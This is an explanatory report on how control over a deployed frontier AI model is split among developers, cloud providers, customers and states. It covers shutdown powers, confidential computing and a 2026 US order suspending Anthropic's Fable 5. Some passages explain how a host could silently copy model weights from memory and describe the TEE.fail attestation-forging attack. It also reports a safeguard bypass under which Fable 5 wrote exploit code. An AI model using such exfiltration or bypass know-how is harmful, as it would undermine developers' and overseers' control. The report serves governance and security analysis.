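# Who controls a deployed advanced AI system: cloud providers, governments and distributed deployment

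## What does it take to run an advanced AI system, and who holds each part?

An advanced AI system, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a large file of numbers and a program that runs it on specialised chips. When a company deploys the system, or makes it available to users, several parties gain some control over it. The developer trained the model and decides how to release it. A cloud provider often owns or operates the computers on which it runs. Customers pay for access and decide what to ask. Governments have authority over the places where the computers are located and over the companies. A party has some control over a deployed system if it can stop it, copy it, alter it, or direct what people use it for. One party seldom has all four powers, and how they are divided depends largely on who has the files, the machines and the passwords.

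### The parts of a running system

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights, the program for inference (running a trained model to produce answers) and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and shares them, at most, with the cloud companies that run it. But weights are a file, which someone can copy to a drive or send over a network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts preventing weight theft among the jobs of the companies that supply computing capacity.

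The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI, and a large data centre houses tens of thousands of them. Cloud companies own most of the accelerators used by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Both developers own very little of the hardware they use, according to estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing capacity.

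Electricity comes from a utility and network links from telecommunications carriers. Cruzes (2026), a network engineer, writes in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* that a single AI site needs tens to hundreds of megawatts and that chips are unusable without enough power and cooling. Cruzes also separates legal sovereignty (jurisdiction and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty (the practical ability to observe a system and act on it). The distinction applies to companies as much as to countries, since a developer can legally own a model's weights but have no access to the machines that run them.

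Cloud providers start, stop and configure customers' machines through the control plane, a layer of software and accounts. The provider operates it and lets each customer control only its own machines. Someone with the right administrator's password can therefore shut down a system from another continent, while an intruder who gets into the data center without one may be able to do little more than cut the power.

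Stored files, including the model's weights, can be encrypted so that a stolen disk can't be read without the key. The cloud provider normally runs the service that stores the keys, and the customer decides which accounts may use them. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, states that its key service gives its own operators no technical means of accessing customer data. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while a chip is processing it, because the chip has to work on decrypted data. Confidential computing narrows this gap with chip features that encrypt data in use.

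User accounts determine who may send the system a request. The developer issues accounts for its own service, and a cloud provider issues them for the models it resells.

Running the system also takes people to repair the machines and update the software, most of whom work for the cloud provider or the developer. AWS writes that technicians who maintain its rented servers can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which opens customer data. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* adds that no AWS employee or system can log in to these servers or read their memory. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own design. They concern what an individual technician can do, while AWS as a company still writes the software that enforces the limits.

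### The four powers

Stopping a system means making it unavailable, to everyone or to chosen users, by cutting the power, shutting down machines or closing accounts. Copying it means obtaining the weights in a runnable form. Altering it means changing how it behaves by retraining the weights, swapping in another version, or editing the filters and standing instructions around the model. Directing it means deciding who can use it, for which tasks and on what terms.

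One party can hold some of these powers without the others. A power company can stop every machine at a site by cutting the electricity, but it learns nothing about the weights that way. A thief who has taken the weights can run, retrain and direct the stolen copy but cannot stop the original. The power company can restore electricity in an afternoon, but the developer cannot recall the stolen copy.

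A party that reads users' prompts learns what people are doing with the system and may close an account in response. But reading alone does not change the system, so it is not one of the four.

### Common arrangements

In the simplest case, a developer runs its model in its own data centre and holds the weights, the chips, the control plane and the accounts. Only the utility, the carriers and the state are outside the company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the capacity it used, and SpaceX has since acquired it. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions are in much the same position, since they presumably run mostly on their parent companies' chips.

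OpenAI and Anthropic rent machines from cloud providers. The developer installs its own weights and software and manages them through the provider's control plane, while the provider keeps the buildings, the chips and the ability to switch machines off. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and now also from SpaceX. A provider doesn't always own the machines it rents out. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from smaller cloud firms and rents it on to its own customers.

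A cloud provider has a limited view of what its customers do. Heim and colleagues judge that it could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell training from inference and to measure how much computing a customer has used. It cannot see finer details, such as which data went into training, without access to the customer's code and data.

Through a cloud marketplace, the provider sells access to the model itself instead of bare machines. On Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model software to AWS, which copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one per developer in each region. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see logs, prompts or answers. Who pays for the machines does not reliably show who controls them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for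 the capacity used to run its resold models and OpenAI did not before 2026, but even a developer that pays may be unable to move the machines to other work.

However, a cloud provider that sells a model through its marketplace does not always run the inference. On Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent of Bedrock, Claude runs on machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Microsoft, which supplies the sign-in and access controls, describes the same split. Tech Wire Asia (2026) also describes a second option on Foundry, in which Anthropic's own infrastructure handles prompts and outputs and the data may leave Azure.

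A customer can also hold the weights, as is normal with an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. The developer cannot shut down the customer's copy, because it does not depend on the developer's servers. A cloud provider may well still be involved, since customers without their own chips have to rent them and the large clouds also sell access to open-weight models. AWS does treat such models differently. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping flagged traffic to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days but exempts gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published for download.

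In a distributed deployment, several parties hold the machines. These parties are independent of each other or located in different jurisdictions, and each runs either a full copy of the model or part of it.

### Who owns the machines, and where they stand

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone has around a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022. These figures are approximate because they are based on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and they leave out smuggled chips.

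Use of AI chips is spread differently from ownership. Epoch AI measures use in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceX's AI division. The margins of error for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI finds that most AI capacity probably goes to users other than the top developers.

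The cloud market as a whole is almost as concentrated. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2026: AWS had 26 per cent of a $167.7 billion market, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. AI-specific services made up about a third of the total. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts the next largest provider, Oracle, at 4 per cent, followed by SpaceX at 3 and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2 each. AWS lost three points in a year and Google gained three, so the growth of AI has shifted market share among the leaders more than it has reduced their combined share.

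All three leaders are American companies, but the United States makes up only 44 per cent of the market by geography, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). At least 17 percentage points of their combined 61 per cent share must therefore come from other countries.

According to Epoch AI, it is fairly common for the large US cloud companies to build AI data centres outside the United States. Two states then have some power over the system. The host state is the country where the data centre stands, and the home state is the country whose law governs the developer or cloud provider as a company. For an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt, Germany is the host state and the United States is the home state. Germany can use seizure, sending officers to the building to take possession of the machines. The United States can try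 coercion, ordering Amazon to act through the control plane without anyone crossing a border.

The user's location determines neither the host state nor the home state. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Foundry did not yet guarantee customers that Claude would run inside the European Union. A request from a European clinic could therefore run in the United States, which would then be both host and home state.

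### One request to a resold model

Suppose an insurance company has built an office application on Bedrock, and an employee uses it to ask Claude Fable 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, to summarise a claim.

The request starts in the insurer's software. The insurer can read, refuse or rewrite it, and will usually add standing instructions. Its administrators can also block access to the model. AWS's *Data retention* includes a ready-made policy that an organisation can use to stop all its accounts from letting AWS keep any prompts or answers. Using Fable 5 ordinarily requires letting AWS keep them, so in most organisations the policy makes the model unavailable to every employee.

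The text then crosses the internet in encrypted form. A carrier can drop it, but cannot read it or change it unnoticed.

A request enters AWS at an endpoint, a network address that belongs to a named region, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. AWS checks the account and its retention setting. For Fable 5, the customer must have agreed to let AWS keep the text and have people review it. Otherwise, AWS returns an error and the request never reaches the model. AWS can also suspend a customer's access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't answer questions about its use.

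AWS then runs inference on the copy of the model in its own account. AWS says it designed Mantle, the software that runs models on Bedrock, so that its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data. As a company, AWS could presumably still change that software to give them access. Anthropic cannot enter the account, so it can neither read nor block this request. It had its influence earlier, through how it trained the model and the conditions it set for AWS. If the insurer has switched on cross-region inference, AWS may process the request in another region and will store the retained text there, which can involve a different host state.

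After the answer returns to the employee, AWS keeps the exchange, along with all other traffic to Fable 5, for up to 30 days. It runs automated abuse detection on this traffic, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS promises zero operator access on Bedrock but explicitly makes an exception for this process. Anthropic requires the human review as a condition of access but does not receive the text. Customers who qualify for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme are exempt from retention until the end of 2026.

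These terms have changed since the model's launch in June 2026, when customers had to choose a setting that allowed AWS to share their text with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's entire value had been its neutral position between companies and model developers (InfoQ, 2026). By November, AWS had relabelled the setting as a legacy option and said that it shares no content with developers. Commercial terms therefore partly determine who may read a request, and the two companies can revise those terms within months.

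The table gives each party's position when a cloud provider resells and runs a closed model, as AWS does with Claude on Bedrock. The rows for states describe what states can do in practice, which may be more than the law permits.

| Party | Stop | Copy | Alter | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own service; the resold copy only through the provider | Yes, it has the original weights | New versions; no direct access to the resold copy | Through training and conditions of sale |
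| Cloud provider | Yes | Yes in practice, since it already has a copy | Yes in practice, since it runs the model | By choosing which customers and uses to serve |
| Business customer | Its own use only | No | Its own instructions and settings only | Yes, within the terms of use |
| Power or network company | Yes, at the sites it serves | No | No | No |
| Thief with the weights | The stolen copy only | Yes | The stolen copy only | The stolen copy only |
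| Host state | Yes, at sites on its territory | By seizure, if it can get past the encryption | By seizure with usable weights, or by coercion of the operator | By coercion of the operator |
| Home state | By order to the company | By order to the company | By order to the company | By order to the company |

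## What can a cloud provider do to a system it hosts?

A cloud provider can stop a hosted system within minutes, and it can copy the weights unless the developer has encrypted them so that the provider can't read them. It can also alter the model or redirect its use, but outsiders have a fair chance of noticing either change.

### Stopping a system

A provider can stop or limit a system in several ways. Suspending the customer's account shuts down the machines and blocks access to stored data. The provider can also revoke credentials, the passwords and digital keys that staff and software use to sign in. The machines may then keep running for a time, but the customer can no longer manage them. Finally, the provider can withhold capacity by declining to renew a lease or to supply more chips as use grows. The customer then has to turn users away or serve them more slowly.

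On 19 May 2026 an automated process at Google Cloud wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' applications. Railway had 3 million users, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). The same action also affected many other accounts, and Google did not warn any of the customers individually, according to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). Railway found the cause at 22:19 UTC, filed an urgent ticket and contacted its account manager at Google. It had access to the account again by 22:29, but its machines were still stopped and its disks unreachable. The disks came back at 23:54 and the network at about 01:30. The outage lasted around eight hours.

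Railway also ran applications on AWS and on its own hardware, and those machines kept running. But the servers that directed users to them got the routes from software on Google Cloud. When the stored copies of those routes expired, users could no longer reach any Railway application. An AI developer that rents from several clouds has the same weakness if its sign-in or routing system runs in only one of them.

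### What the contracts allow

The largest developers negotiate their own contracts with providers, most of which are not public. The standard terms show what ordinary customers accept.

AWS's customer agreement (2026), updated in June, lets the company suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" on a range of grounds. Google Cloud's terms, as of April 2026, give customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy but allow immediate suspension in urgent cases. Google describes its appeal process separately, in *Project suspension guidelines*. Microsoft's standard online agreement, dated 2019 and still posted in 2026, limits a suspension to the minimum necessary part of the service.

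| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Security risk, harm to other customers, possible liability, suspected fraud, material breach, non-payment, insolvency | Breach of the use policy or other restrictions, danger to the service, suspected intrusion, legal compliance, late payment | Breach of terms, non-payment, risk of unauthorised access to data, unanswered infringement claim |
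| Notice | At the time of suspension | 24 hours to correct a breach of the use policy; none in urgent cases | In advance, except in urgent cases; 30 days for non-payment |
| Appeal | None in the suspension clause | Through a link in the notification email or through support | None in the suspension clause |
| If the problem remains | AWS may terminate after 30 days | Google marks the project for deletion after nine months | Microsoft may terminate and delete data after 60 days |

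AWS and Google can also end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. That is little time to move a large AI service, because few companies have enough spare accelerators to run it.

AWS may terminate immediately "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". Because a request is enough, a customer could lose its service without a court or agency having compelled AWS to act. AWS may also terminate immediately if its relationship with a technology supplier ends, which could presumably affect customers who use another company's model through Bedrock.

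Compensation is small compared with the possible loss. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and service unavailability, and it caps most other claims at the previous 12 months' fees. It can keep charging a customer during a suspension. Google has a similar cap. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google widened its powers in September 2026. It may now suspend customers who use slow payment methods if it judges that they may not pay, and it may terminate without allowing 30 days to fix a breach if it judges that the breach cannot be fixed.

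The use policies are broad. AWS (2021) prohibits illegal activity, incitement to violence, attacks on computer systems and any use that would "violate the rights of others", and it may remove or disable offending material. Its service terms give customers two business days to take down prohibited content before AWS acts. In 2021 AWS disabled an Islamic State propaganda site after the Washington Post found it on AWS servers, as ITPro's *AWS to expand Trust and Safety team amid fight against harmful content* reports.

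### Copying the weights

A rented machine is usually virtual. The provider runs a program called a hypervisor, which divides a physical computer's processor and memory among customers. Without special protection, whoever controls the hypervisor can read each customer's memory. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the decrypted weights and their key both end up in memory.

A provider could copy a model quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit network link can carry in under 15 minutes. The original keeps running as before, so users see no sign of the copying. To detect it, the developer would depend on logs that the provider keeps.

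Contracts differ on when a provider may look at customers' content. AWS promises not to access it except to maintain or provide the service or to comply with the law. Google reserves the right to review customers' applications and data when it investigates a possible breach of its use policy. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run but have the technical ability to do so.

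### Altering and directing

The same access lets a provider replace the weights with a modified version or add hidden instructions to every request. Either change is harder to conceal than copying the weights because it alters the answers users see.

Testers can detect even small changes to a hosted model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent prompts to commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models and compared the answers statistically with those from the published weights. Eleven of the 31 services gave detectably different answers. Providers often compress models to save memory, so these differences are not evidence of sabotage. Only the developer and hosts of a closed model have a reference copy, but the developer can buy access like any other customer and run the same test. The test would probably miss a change that took effect only when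 a prompt contained a rare phrase.

Cloud providers openly direct how customers use their services by setting policies. Microsoft bars police departments in the United States from using its Azure facial recognition service and may suspend violators immediately. Google Cloud applies its acceptable use policy to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. AWS has a separate policy for AI services. A provider could also direct use covertly by giving some customers faster service than others. This would be difficult to detect because the answers would stay the same and each customer sees only its own waiting times.

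### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to let a developer use a provider's machines without trusting the provider with the weights. The details differ between manufacturers, but the usual steps are as follows.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor and publishes the information needed to check its signatures.
2. The provider starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the hypervisor can assign the memory but sees only scrambled data.
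3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software that has started, a short number that changes if anyone changes the software. It signs the fingerprint together with details of the hardware. This signed report is the attestation.
4. The AI accelerator produces an attestation of its own. The protected machine checks it and sets up an encrypted connection to the accelerator.
5. The developer's key server, which should run outside the provider's control, compares the reports with a list of approved hardware and software. If they match, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only the protected machine can open.
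6. The protected machine decrypts the weights and begins inference.

If the provider has modified the software, the fingerprint no longer matches and the key server does not release the key, so the provider has only an encrypted file. An administrator who inspects the running machine should also be unable to read the weights or the users' prompts. The technique protects against copying and some kinds of alteration, but only if the developer decides which software is approved. If the provider writes the software and also controls the keys, the developer still has to trust the provider.

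Encryption does not prevent a shutdown. The provider can cut the power, refuse to start the machine or block the network connection through which the decryption key would arrive. Encryption also does not stop a flaw in the approved software from leaking the weights.

In tests, confidential computing has slowed language models only modestly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that it slowed typical requests by less than 7 per cent, and almost not at all for the largest model and the longest requests they tried. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the accelerator. Large models spend more of their time calculating inside the accelerator, so this delay affects them less. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) measured a slowdown of 4 to 8 per cent on the same type of chip, which also shrank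 as the workload grew.

The H100 dates from 2022, and these results don't carry over directly to the largest models. Those models run across many accelerators that continuously exchange data, and this traffic must be encrypted too. Nvidia, which makes the chips, claims that its newer Blackwell generation encrypts the traffic and runs nearly as fast as it does without protection.

Researchers have repeatedly found errors in the built-in software of chips used for confidential computing, and an observer can sometimes infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory use. Physical access is a more serious problem, because a cloud provider has it to every machine it owns. In the TEE.fail attack, published in October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to observe traffic between a server processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys and could then forge attestations.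 Chip manufacturers generally don't promise that their products will resist such attacks. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious administrator, but much less against a determined provider or a state that has taken over the provider's building.

### Three refusals of service

Sanctions sometimes force a provider to cut off a customer. In the three cases below, no published order required the cutoff, and the provider described the decision as its own.

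Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks on 1 December 2010, days after the site began to publish American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks had moved to Amazon's servers during attacks on its Swedish host. Staff of Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had asked Amazon about the site. Amazon denied that a government inquiry was the reason. It said that WikiLeaks did not own the rights to the documents and could not have removed everything that might endanger people. Amazon did not mention a warning period in its statement. Almost any host could replace Amazon because a collection of documents needs so little computing power. WikiLeaks was back on Swedish servers almost at once, and within days supporters were running hundreds of copies.

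Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, had more trouble. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the company's account late the next day. AWS cited 98 posts it had reported to Parler over several weeks, which it said encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing among other things that the contract gave it 30 days to fix the problem.

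On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal court in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found that Parler was unlikely to win on the contract, because its terms also allowed AWS to suspend or terminate immediately, and Parler had not denied breaching it. She also found very little evidence for Parler's claim that AWS had conspired with Twitter. The ruling covered only Parler's request for emergency relief. Parler dropped the federal case in March, before any final judgment, and sued in a state court. The site had already returned on 15 February with a smaller hosting company, after about five weeks offline.

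The most recent case involves AI services directly. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Intelligence sources cited by Lawfare said the unit had turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to hold an entire population's calls. Microsoft, whose standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by the unit (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

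Microsoft told Israeli officials about the breach the week before, according to Guardian reporting cited in The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*. By then the unit had apparently already moved its data. The Guardian's sources said that as much as 8,000 terabytes had been in a Dutch data centre and left the country within days of the August article (CBS News). Sources said the data might be moving to AWS, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Protesters pointed out that the cut-off covered a small subset of services to one unit and left most of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military in place (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

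These customers recovered by moving elsewhere, not by persuading the provider or winning in court, and they recovered faster when a substitute was easier to find. Because so few companies can supply the chips, a leading AI developer would probably find moving much harder than Parler did, unless it already rented from a second provider.

### Providers as intermediaries for regulation

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments put these powers to deliberate use. Airlines already check passengers' identities and banks report suspicious payments. In the same way, cloud companies would help to enforce rules on the most powerful AI systems, in four roles:

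- As securers, they would protect weights and other secrets from theft.
- As record keepers, they would retain information about who uses large amounts of computing power.
- As verifiers, they would confirm customers' identities and check whether the type and scale of their work matched what they had reported.
- As enforcers, they would restrict customers who broke the rules, for instance by refusing to run an unlicensed model or by disabling a system that spread like a computer worm.

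This approach appeals to regulators because there are few large providers and each serves several developers. The proposal also covers companies that use their own data centres, so Google, for example, could not avoid the rules by hosting its own systems. It excludes services that sell access to a ready-made model, so it would mostly not cover a marketplace such as Bedrock, even though the provider there has the most direct control over the model.

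The United States took a first step toward this record-keeping with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which called for providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Tan describes a narrower measure still before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, which had again passed the House of Representatives by May 2026. It would let the Commerce Department treat remote use of advanced chips as an export, and providers would then have to verify their customers' identities.

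One objection is privacy. Heim and colleagues answer that the data that cloud providers already hold would be enough for much of the work, and that their rules would apply to a few companies with very large workloads. Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove further details without revealing their data. Heim and colleagues concede that governments could misuse expanded reporting and that some existing proposals may be too broad.

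In its review of Unit 8200, Microsoft examined financial statements, internal documents and messages, but did not open the unit's files. These records were enough to support parts of the Guardian's report of misuse. But Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Business records had apparently not led Microsoft to discover the misuse itself during the years when the unit was a customer.

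Tan notes that customers can also evade the scheme by dividing a large training job among several data centres or hiding behind shell companies. Providers would bear most of the burden of vetting, and foreign operators might respond by buying Chinese chips. Heim and colleagues themselves expect AI work to move to countries with laxer rules unless several governments adopt the scheme together.

The objection about power is harder to answer. A provider that verifies and enforces the rules has a legal reason to inspect its customers and an official justification for cutting them off. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also build AI models that compete with those of the developers they host. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the competition concerns but expect a limited effect, because the rules would apply to so few companies. But those are the companies the providers compete with, so the narrow scope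 does little to remove the conflict of interest. Requiring an outside body to approve each refusal would help more.

### What restrains a provider

A cloud provider's strongest reason not to cut off a leading developer is the revenue it would lose. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would lose a large part of its expected income and be left with idle chips. Smaller customers have less of this protection. Parler, for example, had no comparable importance to AWS.

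Standard contracts do little to restrain providers because they allow termination without cause and cap damages. A powerful customer can obtain better terms. The Guardian, as relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that when Israel negotiated Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Google and Amazon, officials feared that pressure from employees or shareholders might lead the companies to withdraw service. According to the Guardian, the resulting contract forbids the companies to cut Israel off even if they find that it has violated their terms of service. If that is accurate, Google and Amazon gave up the power that Microsoft used against Unit 8200.

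Concern for its reputation can lead a provider either to keep serving a customer or to cut it off. Other customers may leave a provider that cuts off service abruptly, while employees and the public may object if it keeps serving an unpopular customer. Microsoft acted after press coverage and protests by its staff.

The largest cloud providers have invested in the developers they host. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its reorganisation in October 2025. Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google owned about 14 per cent of it, without voting rights or a board seat. A provider that shuts down a developer it partly owns reduces the value of its investment. The stake can also give it influence over the developer that a provider without one would lack. US Federal Trade Commission staff found in a January 2025 report that such partnerships had given cloud companies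 consultation rights, some control over developers' decisions and access to sensitive technical and business information. Some of the partnerships required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud.

These ties make an abrupt commercial cut-off of OpenAI or Anthropic unlikely, but they don't guarantee that a provider will side with the developer. Amazon reportedly raised a warning about Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 despite its stake in the company.

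## Can a government switch off a deployed model?

The US government did so in June 2026. On a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreigners' access to the company's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so by that night it had cut off every customer worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. A customer's lawsuit over the order's legality ended the following week without a ruling.

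### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything resembling help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

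A week before the launch, President Trump had issued an executive order on advanced AI. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme that would let developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026). *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, notes that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing at the time. Anthropic had also tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before release.

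The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints its report. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it now needed a licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He warned of civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

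Under US export rules, the term "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as companies incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore applied to a Canadian on a work visa in California, even one who worked for Anthropic.

### Why everyone lost access

Blocking users whose internet addresses appeared foreign would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic says that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. Business customers made the problem harder, since one company's account may serve thousands of employees whose citizenship Anthropic has no reason to know.

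The penalties also encouraged caution, because Anthropic risked prosecution if it served a foreigner by mistake but only an unhappy customer if it blocked an American. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. American companies would presumably have had more reason to complain to the government if they lost access themselves than if only foreigners did.

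Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry lost the models too. On Bedrock, AWS runs a copy of the model in an account that Anthropic cannot access, so AWS must have carried out the shutdown there. AWS had a legal reason to cooperate, because the U.S. Code makes it a violation to help another person break the export rules. A letter to one company could therefore stop copies of the model that other companies were running. Anthropic's older models remained available everywhere.

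### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, summarises Sacks's account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), published three days after the order. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a last resort.

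The partner was reportedly Amazon, an Anthropic investor and cloud provider. Reddie writes that an Amazon researcher's findings reached officials through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic has confirmed that the findings came from Amazon researchers, but has not said who passed them on. Amazon could, on its own, have stopped selling Fable 5 on Bedrock. If the reports are right, its warning led to the model's removal from competitors' clouds as well.

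Anthropic replied on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which unlocks one particular behaviour. It said no tester had found a universal bypass of Fable 5, one that would unlock a range of dangerous abilities. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The company argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to bypasses, and that developers would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow finding justified a recall.

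After two more weeks of review, Anthropic said that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail not in its first statement. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, released in 2025. A cybersecurity researcher quoted by the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, had also reviewed the findings and considered them ordinary defensive work.

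Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result. They are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not dangerous, since other developers' models could produce the same thing, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and a bypass demonstrated on easy problems might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says this bypass exposed none of those stronger abilities, but Lutnick's letter contained no evidence against which to check that claim.

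In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified about the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. According to S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

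Anthropic, however, reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kessler, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap and CAISI may have reached its view after the order. But it is unclear which technical finding led Commerce to act.

Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send a letter like this one without their approval. So Commerce could impose the restriction with less review than Anthropic would have faced if it had applied for an exception.

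### How access came back

Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Three days later, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to end the restriction.

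On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the order in a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. About 100 organisations regained access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for releasing its models.

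Fable 5 stayed offline. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because the government could approve each organisation that used it, which it could not do for a product open to the public.

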